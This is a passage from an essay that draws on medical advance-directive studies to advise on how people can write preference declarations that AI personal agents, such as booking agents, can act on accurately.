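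The subjects were physicians, who know what a ventilator or a feeding tube involves, so medical ignorance can't explain why their middle goals predicted so little. Patients' extreme goals may not predict as well as the physicians' did, since a patient may say "do everything" without knowing what everything includes.

The same distinction probably applies to value declarations. "Always book the cheapest ticket, whatever the airline or the hour" is an extreme goal, and an agent could use it to choose most flights. "Careful with money" is a middle goal. Unfortunately, most people's sincere goals for travel and shopping are middle goals, because they care about several things at once.

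### How well one choice predicts another

The alternative is to predict a person's choices from their other choices. Emanuel, Barry and colleagues (1994) examined this in *Can Patients' Stated Treatment Choices Be Used to Infer Unstated Choices?*, using the answers of 495 outpatients. A choice about one treatment strongly predicted choices about other treatments in the same scenario, but predicted choices in a different scenario less strongly.

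The earlier Boston survey fits this pattern. In *Advance directives for medical care*, outpatients' answers varied little between very different treatments but a lot between scenarios. They refused treatment in 57% of their responses for a coma with a chance of recovery, 79% for dementia, 85% for a persistent vegetative state and 87% for dementia with a terminal illness. Age, health and other personal characteristics were not useful for predicting a particular person's preferences. A plausible explanation is that people first decide whether they would want to be kept alive in a given state, and their answers about treatments such as dialysis and ventilators mostly follow from that.

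The form's layout may exaggerate the effect. Someone who works through a list of treatments for one scenario in a few minutes may repeat an answer to be consistent or to save time. If people had answered about dialysis in March and ventilators in June, their answers might have agreed less. The layout less easily explains the weaker prediction across scenarios, since the same person completed the whole form and had the same reasons to be consistent throughout.

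### Measuring how much an answer reveals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly one answer predicts another. For example, to find out whether refusing dialysis predicts refusing a ventilator, a researcher divides the share of ventilator refusers who also refuse dialysis by the share of ventilator accepters who refuse dialysis. If those shares were 72% and 2% (invented figures), the ratio would be 36. A ratio of 1 would mean that refusing dialysis was equally common in both groups, so it would not help predict a patient's answer about ventilators.

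To use the ratio, start with the odds before the answer is known and multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

If half of all patients would refuse a ventilator, the odds that a given patient would refuse one are 1 to 1. If refusing dialysis has a likelihood ratio of 36, learning that the patient would refuse it raises those odds to 36 to 1, which is a probability of 36/37, or about 97%. A ratio of 6.1 gives 6.1/7.1, or about 86%, and a ratio of 2.5 gives 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

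The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points from the Boston outpatients' answers about dementia with a terminal illness. They refused treatment in 87% of their responses and did not refuse it in 13%.

| Chance before the answer is known | With a ratio of 2.5 | With a ratio of 6.1 | With a ratio of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
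| 87% (predicting a refusal) | 94% | 98% | over 99% |
| 13% (predicting anything else) | 27% | 48% | 84% |

In the 87% row, the majority answer is already refusal, so the extra answer doesn't change any decisions or raise accuracy. In the 13% row, an answer that points towards treatment with a ratio of 6.1 still leaves the surrogate slightly short of even odds. Patients with unusual wishes must therefore give much stronger evidence than other patients before anyone should predict that they'll differ from the majority.

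Multiplying the ratios of several moderately revealing answers is valid only if the answers are independent, both among people who would refuse the treatment in question and among those who would accept it. Two such answers with a ratio of 6.1 each would have a combined ratio of about 37, which turns even odds into a 97% chance. But answers about the same scenario probably aren't independent. If nearly everyone who refuses dialysis in a coma also refuses a feeding tube in a coma, the second refusal adds little information, and the chance stays close to 86%.

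### A drafting rule for personal agents

All of these studies concern medical treatment, so any rule for personal agents has to be inferred from them. They suggest filling a declaration with the cases whose answers reveal the most about the principal's other choices.

An agent has to decide whether its principal would accept a one-stop flight to a friend's wedding if it saved $95 and added two hours. Suppose half of all travellers would. The company that makes the agent has room for one question on its setup page, and is choosing between "Would you change planes on a family visit to save $10?" and "Would you change planes on a family visit to save $100?" The table gives invented figures for how travellers would answer each one.

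| Setup question | Yes, among those who would take the one-stop to the wedding | Yes, among those who would not | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Agent's accuracy on the wedding flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change planes to save $10? | 10% | 1% | 10 | about 55% |
| Change planes to save $100? | 90% | 15% | 6 | about 88% |

A yes to the $10 question is the more revealing answer, but only 5 or 6 travellers in every hundred give it. The rest say no, and the agent learns almost nothing from that. The $100 question splits travellers roughly in half, and both answers are informative, since a no lowers the chance of accepting the one-stop from 50% to about 11%. Setup questions, like test cases, should therefore be ones that people answer differently.

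A principal who writes their own declaration, by contrast, already knows their answers. Someone who would change planes to save $10 should write that down first, because a stranger would not have guessed it and the agent can infer that they would do the same for almost any larger saving. They can leave out "I prefer a non-stop flight if the price is the same", because the agent would have assumed it anyway.

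The next case should come from a different situation. If travel choices resemble the treatment choices in the 1994 study, five cases about family visits would largely repeat one another, and an agent could infer much less from them about a work trip or a journey with a small child. Two lines about different situations might then be more useful than ten similar ones, which matters in a settings field that holds about 250 words. For example, a user could write: "For a family visit I'd change planes to save $100 if it adds no more than two hours. For a funeral, book the non-stop even if it costs $300 more."

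The weak point in the analogy is that it's hard to decide what counts as a situation. The medical forms defined situations by the patient's condition, which mattered more than the type of treatment in the Boston data. Nobody has shown that the purpose of a trip matters in the same way for travel. For some people the important difference might be who pays, or whether the flight leaves before seven in the morning. A principal can get a rough idea of which differences matter to them by looking through past bookings for pairs of trips on which they made opposite choices, and asking how the trips differed.

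Adding a threshold takes little extra writing and makes an answer to a specific case apply to more cases. An agent that reads "I'd take the one-stop at $290 over the non-stop at $420" can infer that the principal would also accept a stop for a larger saving on a similar trip, but not whether they would accept one to save $60. "I'd change planes for $80 or more" settles both cases. However, the threshold may be falsely precise, since a person who has never thought about the question may give a number just because the form has a space for one.

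### What a list of cases misses

The strongest argument for writing down values is that no list of cases can foresee everything. *Respecting End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (Crane, Wittink and Doukas) describes a patient with advanced cancer who had told her doctor that she did not want resuscitation if her heart stopped. In hospital she developed a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, which her directive didn't mention. Her heart had not stopped, so the hospital doctor felt obliged to put her on a ventilator and give her drugs to support her blood pressure. She was too ill to explain what she wanted, and her records contained little about the values behind her refusal.

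An AI travel agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A storm cancels the second leg of a journey at ten at night, and the agent can book either a hotel or a seat on a night bus. The user has written careful answers to specific cases about prices and stops, but none of them applies. The declaration "I would rather arrive late than exhausted" would be enough for the agent to choose the hotel, even though the user had never imagined the storm.

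The hospital case supports values less clearly than it first appears to. The patient's refusal of resuscitation was some evidence that she would refuse a ventilator, because choices within one medical situation strongly predict each other. The doctor may have hesitated because the directive covered only one event and gave no leeway to go beyond it. Nor would every value have helped. "Life is sacred" would not have helped the doctor decide, as Pearlman and colleagues' two religious women show, but "I don't want machines to keep me going now that the cancer can't be cured" would probably have settled the matter.

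Crane and colleagues say that a treatment-by-treatment directive cannot document value-based decisions. Doukas and McCullough had already offered a way around this by attaching the reason to each directive. For a personal agent, a case with a reason might read: "For a family visit I'd change planes to save $100, because nobody minds when I arrive." The case records one trade-off, and the reason shows which feature of the trip made the delay acceptable. An agent could then infer that the saving matters less when somebody is waiting at the airport, although the principal never wrote a case about that. But the stated reason has to be the real one. If the principal actually changes planes on family visits because they like the airport in Amsterdam, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions about other trips.

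Some values are absolute, such as "never buy leather" and "no flights on the Sabbath", and need no cases because they settle nearly every choice they apply to. In this way they resemble the extreme goals in Fischer and colleagues' study. A principal can write these values as plain sentences and use cases for values that compete with each other, such as saving money and protecting the environment.

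## Which written formats help a reader decide

A statement can be closely related to someone's choices and still help a reader little, because the reader may already know its content or may misread it. Medical researchers have therefore run experiments in which someone reads a patient's directive and then predicts what the patient would choose.

### Relatives gain little from reading a directive

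Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, studied what appear to be the same 401 pairs of older outpatients and surrogates as Smucker and colleagues, using the same four treatments and nine illness scenarios. They randomly assigned the pairs to five conditions. In one, the surrogate predicted the patient's choices without any document. In the other four, the surrogate first read a scenario-based or values-based directive that the patient had completed, and either discussed it with the patient or did not.

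None of the four versions made surrogates significantly more accurate in any scenario or for any treatment. With about 80 pairs in each condition, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected one of 15 points.

An earlier trial, summarised in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, had a similar result. Matheis-Kraft and Roberto compared 30 pairs of older women and their proxies who had discussed the women's values with 30 pairs who had not. The discussion made no significant difference on 27 of 30 treatment decisions. One or two of the three exceptions could easily be due to chance, since about one comparison in 20 passes the usual test of significance even when there is no real difference.

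The values-based form may have failed because general values predict treatment choices poorly, which would limit how accurate even a perfect reader could be. The scenario-based form's failure is harder to explain, because that form recorded actual choices. Perhaps the relatives already knew most of what was in it, or perhaps they read it and still gave the answer they preferred themselves. A new AI agent would not already know what was in the form, and it would favor its own answer only if its defaults were strong enough to override the text.

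Discussion did have one benefit among pairs in which the patient had no earlier directive: surrogates felt that they understood the patient better and were more comfortable about deciding. That may matter a great deal to a family, but it is as poor a guide to accuracy as the Swiss couples' confidence was. A company that asks users whether they feel their agent understands them could also mistake that feeling for accuracy.

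### Strangers gain more

Coppola and colleagues (2001) reported a companion study of doctors in the same issue of the journal, *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*. They asked 24 primary care doctors to predict the choices of 82 of their own older patients, and 17 emergency and critical care doctors to predict the choices of patients they had never met. The study again covered four treatments and nine scenarios, and the doctors made their predictions with no directive, a values-based directive or a scenario-based one. The table combines the results with those for relatives in the trial by Ditto and colleagues.

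| Reader | Without a directive | With a values-based directive | With a scenario-based directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family surrogate | More accurate than the doctors | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Patient's own doctor | Less accurate than family | No gain | No gain |
| Hospital doctor who had never met the patient | Least accurate | No gain reported | More accurate and more confident in some scenarios |

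The hospital doctors' improvement shows that the scenario-based form contained usable information. It probably gave them some of what a relative would already have known. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from 17 doctors who improved in only some scenarios. If the illnesses on the form closely resembled those in the test, the doctors could also have copied some answers without working out what the patient would want in a new case.

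A new AI agent is in much the same position as the hospital doctor. It knows a lot about flights and what travellers usually want, but nothing about this principal apart from the declaration and the request. It has no family ties to the principal and no grief to cloud its judgement. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that answers about specific cases will help a new agent more than a statement of values.

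The comparison between a booking agent and a hospital doctor gets weaker as the agent accumulates memory. After a year of bookings, the agent is more like the patient's own doctor, whose predictions neither form improved, and the declaration may be useful mainly for decisions that have never come up. Part of the hospital doctors' improvement could also have come from correcting a professional habit of treating too much or too little. A booking agent lacks that habit, and its defaults about flights may need more correction or less. A study of doctors cannot show how much a language model can infer from a paragraph about values.

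### Specific cases have to be the right ones

A small German trial suggests that the cases a form covers affect how well readers can predict the patient's choices from it. Koenig, Asendorf and colleagues (2022), in *SpezPat*, randomly gave patients with advanced lung cancer either the Bavarian justice ministry's standard directive or one designed around the complications that this cancer often causes. The patients then said whether they would want intensive care, resuscitation or antibiotics for an infection with delirium, in each of three states of health. Four doctors tried to predict their answers from the completed forms alone. They matched the patients in 83% of decisions with the cancer form and 60% with the standard one.

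The trial compared general medical scenarios with ones that were likely to arise for these patients. It did not compare scenarios with values, because the standard form also described possible medical situations. For a personal agent, this suggests writing first about the decisions it will face most often. Someone who orders groceries every week but flies only twice a year should probably start with groceries.

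The 23-point difference is probably an overestimate. Koenig and colleagues had planned for 60 patients, but only 31 joined and 15 finished, six of them with the cancer form. Patients who completed a detailed form about their own decline may have had unusually clear wishes. The cancer form also covered much the same complications as the test. The doctors were right every time with either form on two of the three antibiotic questions, because almost every patient wanted the drugs.

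Listing several situations doesn't guarantee that the answers will differ. Portugal's official directive lets people choose which of three medical conditions their instructions apply to. In the trial by Martins and colleagues, each participant, whether patient or surrogate, gave the same 12 answers for all three conditions, so 36 answers provided no more information than 12. All three conditions were irreversible, and Martins and colleagues suspect that participants saw little difference between them. A travel declaration with separate headings for "holiday", "city break" and "weekend away" could easily have the same problem.

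### Following a directive without understanding the patient

Specific wording also makes readers more willing to follow a directive. *Advance directives. Effect of type of directive on physicians' therapeutic decisions* (1993) reports on three surveys mailed to the 444 full-time medical faculty of an American university hospital. Each survey described patients with one type of directive and asked which of 12 treatments the doctors would withhold.

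| Treatments withheld | General statement | Specific instructions | Specific instructions, a named proxy and an earlier talk with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 55% | 71% | 83% |
| Resuscitation | 73% | 84% | 100% |

These figures measure compliance, not accuracy. The survey had no patients' choices to compare with the doctors' answers, so a doctor who withheld everything from anyone with a directive would have scored 100%. The survey also added the proxy and the conversation together, so it can't show how much of the last increase came from each.

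Even with the strongest directive, doctors' willingness to withhold treatment depended on the treatment. They would withhold a ventilator 98% of the time, antibiotics 80% and simple tests 70%, but pain medication only 13%. They presumably doubted that anyone would want to go without pain relief. That doubt is usually sensible, but it works against the rare patient who would accept pain to stay alert. A principal with an unusual wish may need to show that it is deliberate, for example by writing, "Book the 6 a.m. flight even if a later one costs the same, because I want the whole day there."

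A more recent experiment shows how readers can follow directives in general without agreeing on what any of them means. Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues worked with eight French patients with severe chronic illnesses (*Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, 2020). An intensive care doctor met each patient, usually for more than an hour, showed them a video about life support and invited them to write down their wishes in their own words. Then 123 other intensive care doctors made ten decisions about each patient, first from a medical summary alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the patient's directive as well.

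The doctors' average score rose from 4.9 to 6.0 when they had the directives, on a scale from 0 (give every treatment) to 10 (withhold every treatment). The doctors did not agree with each other more when they had the directives. Their agreement was 0.42 without the directives and 0.28 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose for seven of the eight patients, so the doctors seem to have read the directives mainly as a sign that the patient wanted less treatment. Reading them this way made the patients look more alike, which may partly explain the drop in agreement.

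The researchers didn't ask the patients to make the same ten decisions, so the study doesn't measure the doctors' accuracy. But disagreement between the doctors limits how accurate they can be on average. If 60% of doctors would withhold a ventilator from a particular patient and 40% would not, their average accuracy on that question is at most 60%, whatever the patient wants.

The patients had been well informed and wrote about 500 words each, twice what fits in the smaller ChatGPT settings field. Yet they mostly wrote about the end of life, their relatives, fear of pain and not wanting excessive treatment, and rarely mentioned particular life-sustaining treatments. Smirdec and colleagues suggest combining tick boxes for decisions that hold in any situation with free text about values for decisions that depend on the circumstances. They think a tick box suits resuscitation, but free text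 about values is better for dialysis because that decision depends so much on the patient's condition.

Supporters of tick boxes cite the high agreement that researchers have found with POLST (Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment), an American form that records patients' wishes as tick-box medical orders. In one such study, *Evaluation of the Interrater Reliability of End-of-Life Medical Orders*, Lovadini, Fukushima and colleagues (2019) interviewed 64 patients and surrogates in Brazil. Agreement on the main orders was high, although at least one order about life-sustaining treatment differed in five cases. The study tested whether interviews produced consistent orders, not whether a doctor in an emergency would apply them as the patient intended, so it supports tick boxes less than the high agreement suggests.

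Readers can also apply a clear instruction too widely. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a case that a researcher named Mirarchi put to more than 700 doctors. An otherwise healthy 46-year-old woman has a heart attack and her heart stops. Her living will refuses all life-saving treatment, but it applies only to terminal illness, which she doesn't have. Only 43% of the doctors said they would try to save her. American Medical News (2012) reports that 78% of doctors in a national survey, also by Mirarchi's team, misread living wills as do-not-resuscitate orders.

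The doctors in these surveys noticed the refusal but missed its condition. An agent could make the same mistake with "No hotels over $150 when I'm paying" by applying the limit to a trip that the principal's employer is paying for. Putting the condition first might help, as in "When I'm paying, no hotels over $150", although none of these studies tested word order.

### Directives that don't fit the situation

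In real hospitals, a directive often doesn't cover the decision at hand. In *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, Teno and colleagues found 36 directives with specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment in the records of 4,804 patients. Only 22 of the 36 directed doctors to forgo it in the patient's current situation. Care was consistent with the instruction for nine of those 22 patients. Two others may have changed their directives after talking to staff, and doctors may have gone against the directive in the remaining 11 cases.

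There are too few cases to estimate reliably how often doctors disobey directives, but disobedience was not the main problem. Even if every doctor had followed every applicable instruction, the directives would have determined treatment for only about one patient in 200.

In a German study, *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke*, Alonso, Dörr and Szabo (2017) examined the directives of 35 patients who died on a stroke ward. Most directives clearly refused particular treatments, such as resuscitation or artificial feeding, but only 16 described circumstances that matched the patient's condition. Seventeen mentioned permanent unconsciousness, which none of those patients had, while ten mentioned "permanent brain damage", which nine of those patients had.

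When a directive did apply, doctors usually respected the refusals in it, though one patient continued to receive nutrition and three continued to receive fluids. Alonso and colleagues judged whether the directives applied by reading medical records after the patients had died. A doctor at the bedside, who couldn't be sure that the patient was dying, might have found even fewer applicable.

Even doctors treating the same patient can disagree about whether a condition in an advance directive has been met. In *Attending ICU Physicians And Residents Do Not Agree*, Leder, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2015) interviewed senior doctors and trainees about patients in four German intensive care units. They asked whether the exact wording of each directive's conditions, such as "in the event of a terminal illness", matched the patient's state. For the 39 directives that both a senior doctor and a trainee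 judged, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.13).

The differences in meaning that Pearlman and colleagues illustrated with stories also appear among real patients. *Patient, physician, and family member understanding of living wills* reports that a third of 88 hospital patients wanted their living wills to rule out a ventilator only if doctors considered them terminally ill. Just over half wanted to refuse one even with a 10% chance of recovery, and 15% would refuse one even if the chance was 50% or higher. A doctor who applied any one of these thresholds to everyone would misjudge what many of these patients wanted.

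Travel declarations can contain vague conditions. If a principal writes "On long trips I'd pay extra for comfort" and means overnight flights, the agent may pay for a better seat on a four-hour flight. "On flights over seven hours, I'd pay up to $100 for more legroom" has a condition the agent can check and leaves much less to interpretation.

### The dispute over advance care planning

Advance care planning is the wider process in which people think and talk about future treatment, choose a surrogate and record their wishes. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021), palliative care specialists Morrison, Meier and Arnold argue that it doesn't improve care at the end of life. They list eight steps its success depends on, and the table adapts these to an agent that books travel.

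| Step in medicine | Equivalent for a booking agent |
|---|---|
| Patients can state their values and match treatments to them in imagined situations | The principal can say what they would give up on trips they haven't planned yet |
| Clinicians can draw these preferences out | The setup questions draw out preferences that matter |
| Someone documents the preferences | The product saves the declaration |
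| The patient loses the capacity to decide, still has the same preferences, and a directive or surrogate is available | The agent has the declaration when it acts, and the principal's preferences haven't changed |
| Surrogates choose as the patient would have chosen | The agent aims to choose as the principal would, not as the average traveller would |
| Clinicians read the document and bring it into talks with the surrogate | The agent uses the declaration when it compares flights |
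| Clinicians honour the wishes | The agent books accordingly |
| The health system provides the resources | The booking service offers the option the principal would want |

If each step in a chain of eight worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If a better form raised the first step's success rate from 80% to 90%, the whole chain's would rise only from 38% to 43%, a difference that a trial could easily miss. These percentages are invented, and real failures probably cluster in the same hospitals, but the calculation shows how a better form could help a reader without visibly affecting patients' care.

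Morrison and colleagues rely on two large reviews and five trials, each run across several hospitals, clinics or nursing homes. One review covered 80 earlier reviews and found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. The largest trial involved 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes, and the others enrolled between 282 and 1,117 patients each. None of the trials found meaningful differences in patients' quality of life, use of health care or how well care matched their goals.

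Advance care planning produces documents. Pallimed's *Mastodon Advance Care Planning?* (2021) discusses a trial of 765 patients in which 42% of those assigned to planning had a discussion on record, against 4% of those given usual care, but little else seemed to differ. I.M. Matters' *Advance care planning increased with patient-facing interventions* (2025) describes a later trial of 5,810 seriously ill patients. The reported success was again an increase in completed forms, though completing a form is only the third of the eight steps.

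Defenders of planning can reasonably reply that only 139 of the 379 patients (37%) in the first trial's planning group completed the programme. If planning had improved some outcome by 10 percentage points among those patients and done nothing for the rest, the whole group would have improved by less than four points. Such a trial tests the effect of offering planning, which is what a health system needs to know, but it can miss a benefit to the people who take up the offer.

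Other defenders question the measures. In *Plea to rethink advance care planning draws praise and criticism* (Eisenhauer, 2022), the palliative care doctor Ira Byock argues that the field never agreed on how to measure whether care matches a patient's goals, and that existing measures may miss the relief patients and families feel after naming a surrogate and recording their wishes. James Robinson, a former hospital chaplain who coordinates planning at a group of clinics, has seen earlier conversations ease the burden on families at the bedside. Both work for organisations that offer planning and rely mostly on their own observations, but relief is a plausible benefit and fits the greater comfort that Ditto and colleagues found among surrogates.

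Byock's objection about measurement is a good one, but it doesn't support the claim that planning leads to the care people want. If nobody can reliably measure how well care matches people's wishes, nobody has shown that planning improves the match. *Effectiveness of digital tools in promoting advance care planning*, the protocol for a newer review, still states that research has consistently shown that planning improves agreement between patients' preferences and their care. The trials that Morrison and colleagues cite show that the findings have not been consistent.

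A company that makes personal agents can ask its users what they would have chosen, so it has less excuse for reporting only how many of them filled in a settings field.

Some advocates say planning is necessary for good care, though not sufficient. Morrison and colleagues reply that it can do harm, because it takes resources from other kinds of care and because a document can replace a conversation that is still possible. They say this happened in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Diane Meier, one of the three, told Eisenhauer that clinicians often treat an order not to resuscitate as an instruction to give comfort care only. An agent might similarly treat a declaration as permission to stop asking, even when its principal is free to answer and would want to be consulted.

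The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Morrison and colleagues would still have patients appoint a surrogate and would concentrate on decisions as they arise. Meier also suggests that patients discuss one question with their surrogate: what they would want if they could never again recognise or interact with the people they love. Byock thinks many directives are both too complex and too generic, and says most people who reach the list of treatments take the form home and never return it.

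Byock's health system now uses a short form on which patients name a surrogate and tick one of four boxes about their care. According to Byock, patients most often tick the box saying they aren't yet sure which statement they agree with and trust their surrogate to do what is best. If writers haven't worked out their preferences, a better format can't supply them.

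## Drawing out preferences before writing them down

*The Construction of Preference*, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, presents the view that people often form preferences while answering a question, using whatever cues are available, instead of reporting preferences they already held. If so, a value declaration partly reflects the questions the person was asked.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a classic experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which gamblers considered two bets. The first gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price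 on the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about price makes people concentrate on money, while a choice makes them look for a good reason, usually the feature they consider most important. In another experiment he describes, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

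This complicates the advice to put a price threshold in a declaration. A principal who cares about the environment might choose the $420 non-stop over the $290 one-stop, yet say they would pay only $50 to avoid the extra emissions. Neither answer is obviously right. But the agent's job is to choose between flights as the principal would, so it makes sense to work out the threshold from a few choices at different prices instead of asking for a number.

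Even so, people's answers aren't arbitrary. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) claims that people build specific preferences out of more basic values, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every situation. *Values and preferences*, a review article, points out that "constructed" may mean only that a preference changes with the context, as nearly all preferences do. Slovic also reports that the inconsistency between choices and prices eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Preferences about weekly groceries are therefore probably steadier than those about a flight to a funeral, and much steadier than those about ventilators.

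### Boxes that are already ticked

If people work out their preferences while filling in a form, its layout should affect their answers. *The Influence of Default Options on the Expression of End-of-Life Treatment Preferences* (Kressel, Chapman and Leventhal, 2007) tested this by post with 106 outpatients aged 65 or over. One version of the form asked patients to mark the situations in which they would want doctors to withhold treatment, so a blank meant treatment. Another asked them to mark those in which they would want treatment, so a blank meant none. Patients favoured treatment most on the first version, least on the second, and in between on a third that required an explicit answer for every situation.

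Agent settings can have the same problem. "Tick the purchases I must approve" and "Tick the purchases the agent may make alone" collect the same information, but a user who skips the page lets the agent make every purchase alone in the first case and none in the second.

The effect also appears when seriously ill patients fill out real directives. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), randomly gave 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases one of three legally valid directives. One had comfort-oriented care already marked, another had life-extending care marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out the marked option and choose another. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three designs with 515 patients.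 The table gives the share who chose comfort care among patients who returned a completed form.

| Option already marked | 2013 trial (94 forms) | 2020 trial (264 forms) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life-extending care | 43% | 37.5% |

If no patient rejected an option because its box was already marked, the 2013 figures imply that about 43% of patients would have chosen comfort care on any of the forms and 23% on none. The other 34% would have chosen differently depending on which form they received.

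The default also matters where far fewer patients want comfort care. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 32.6% chose comfort care when it was the default, compared with 16.3% when the form had no default.

Halpern and colleagues later telephoned the patients, explained the three versions, read their choices back to them and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues take this as a sign that many patients have no deep-seated preference about such care. That is plausible, but inertia could explain part of it, since a new directive needed two witnesses or a notary. Patients in all three groups were also about equally satisfied with their planning, scoring it above 4.5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on users' satisfaction to find out whether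 its setup page is steering them.

An experiment gives more reason to worry about pre-filled text. Kressel and Chapman (2007), in *The Default Effect in End-of-Life Medical Treatment Preferences*, showed 51 college students one of two sample living wills before they wrote their own. The students tended to write preferences like those in the sample they saw. But the sample had no effect on their later answers to medical scenarios, which are the kind of decisions a living will is supposed to predict.

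In the 2020 trial, the defaults changed what patients wrote but not how long they spent in hospital, their quality of life or where they died. A pre-filled agent setting would probably have more effect, because the agent reads it whenever it acts, while a hospital may never consult the directive. A sentence that the company wrote and the user never noticed could also be mistaken for the user's instruction and override the model's better guess.

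An agent still needs something to do when a field is blank. The company can give it a fallback without recording it as the user's own words. For important settings, the company can require an explicit choice and include "ask me each time" among the options. Pre-filling may also make a declaration less persuasive. In a conference poster, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) report that the odds of someone overriding a patient's preferences were 1.3 times as high if the directive had comfort care as its default, apparently because the default reduced confidence in the directive.

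### Four ways to produce a declaration

Starting from a blank page avoids ticked boxes, but the principal has to remember everything. The alternatives are a questionnaire, an interview and an AI system that asks questions and drafts the text. The last column of the table shows what each might produce for the principal booking a flight.

| Method | Who chooses the questions | Who writes the text | Invented result |
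|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | The principal | The principal | "I care about the environment and I am careful with money" |
| Values questionnaire | Researchers, the same for everyone | Software, from the scores | Protecting nature: well above this person's average |
| Interview | A person or an AI, partly in response to earlier answers | Nobody, or the interviewer in a summary | A story about missing a wedding because of a late connection |
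| AI questions and draft | An AI, about the decisions the agent will make | The AI, with the principal's approval | "Change planes only to save $100 or more" |

People who write down their preferences unaided leave out a lot. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a list of 28 and matched them to what they had written. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 items on average but had written down only 6.0 of them, and 71% had missed at least one of the items they then ranked in their top five. Some of the missed objectives may have been new to the students rather than forgotten, because almost anyone who sees "personal growth potential" on a list will agree that it is relevant, but this explanation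 is less convincing for the items they ranked near the top.

Prompts can reduce the omissions without supplying the answers. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people listed more objectives, of equal quality, when they saw category names or when someone warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives helped less. A setup page could therefore list headings such as "time", "money" and "other people" and tell the principal that most first attempts miss something important.

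A questionnaire covers the same topics for everyone. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. The answers give scores for 19 values, each adjusted to show how much that value matters to the respondent relative to the others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used 152 of these profiles from an American survey to personalise an AI model's advice. For each request, their system multiplied each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and gave the model the two values with the highest products.

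Suppose a user scores +1.4 on tradition, +1.0 on protecting nature and +0.8 on caring for family and friends. If the relevance of these values to a flight for a family visit is 0, 0.5 and 1, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so the model would receive only family and nature. Responses matched users' profiles better with this selection than when the model received all 19 values. This result is useful for anyone with a long declaration, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured which values the advice expressed and explicitly did not try to predict what users would choose. Knowing that this user values family and nature still isn't enough to decide whether to spend $130 on the non-stop.

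### Whether interviews and AI questions predict choices

Interviews looked very promising in 2024, when Park and colleagues built AI agents from two-hour AI-led interviews. The agents reproduced people's answers to survey questions that weren't in the interview, with an accuracy that was a large fraction of people's own consistency when they retook the survey. However, most of those questions were about what a person thinks or is like, and a personal agent has to know what the person would do.

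In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested how well a model could predict people's decisions from an interview. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions about areas of their psychology and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or when to break a rule. A second model, GPT-5, predicted their answers from different parts of the interview.

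| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The interview made essentially no difference. With 46 participants, a gain of a point or two could have gone undetected, but the results largely rule out a gain of more than about three points. The tailored follow-ups also did no better than four questions that were the same for everyone. Among the 26 people who answered both, accuracy was 40.2% with the follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed questions.

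Su and colleagues then had another AI model look for the reason. In 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the interview that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In a further check, the model couldn't see the answers. It found relevant evidence for about half of the 782 person-question pairs, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. The interviews did contain information about personality, since the tailored follow-ups raised the share of correct guesses about a person's Myers-Briggs type from 33% to 54%.

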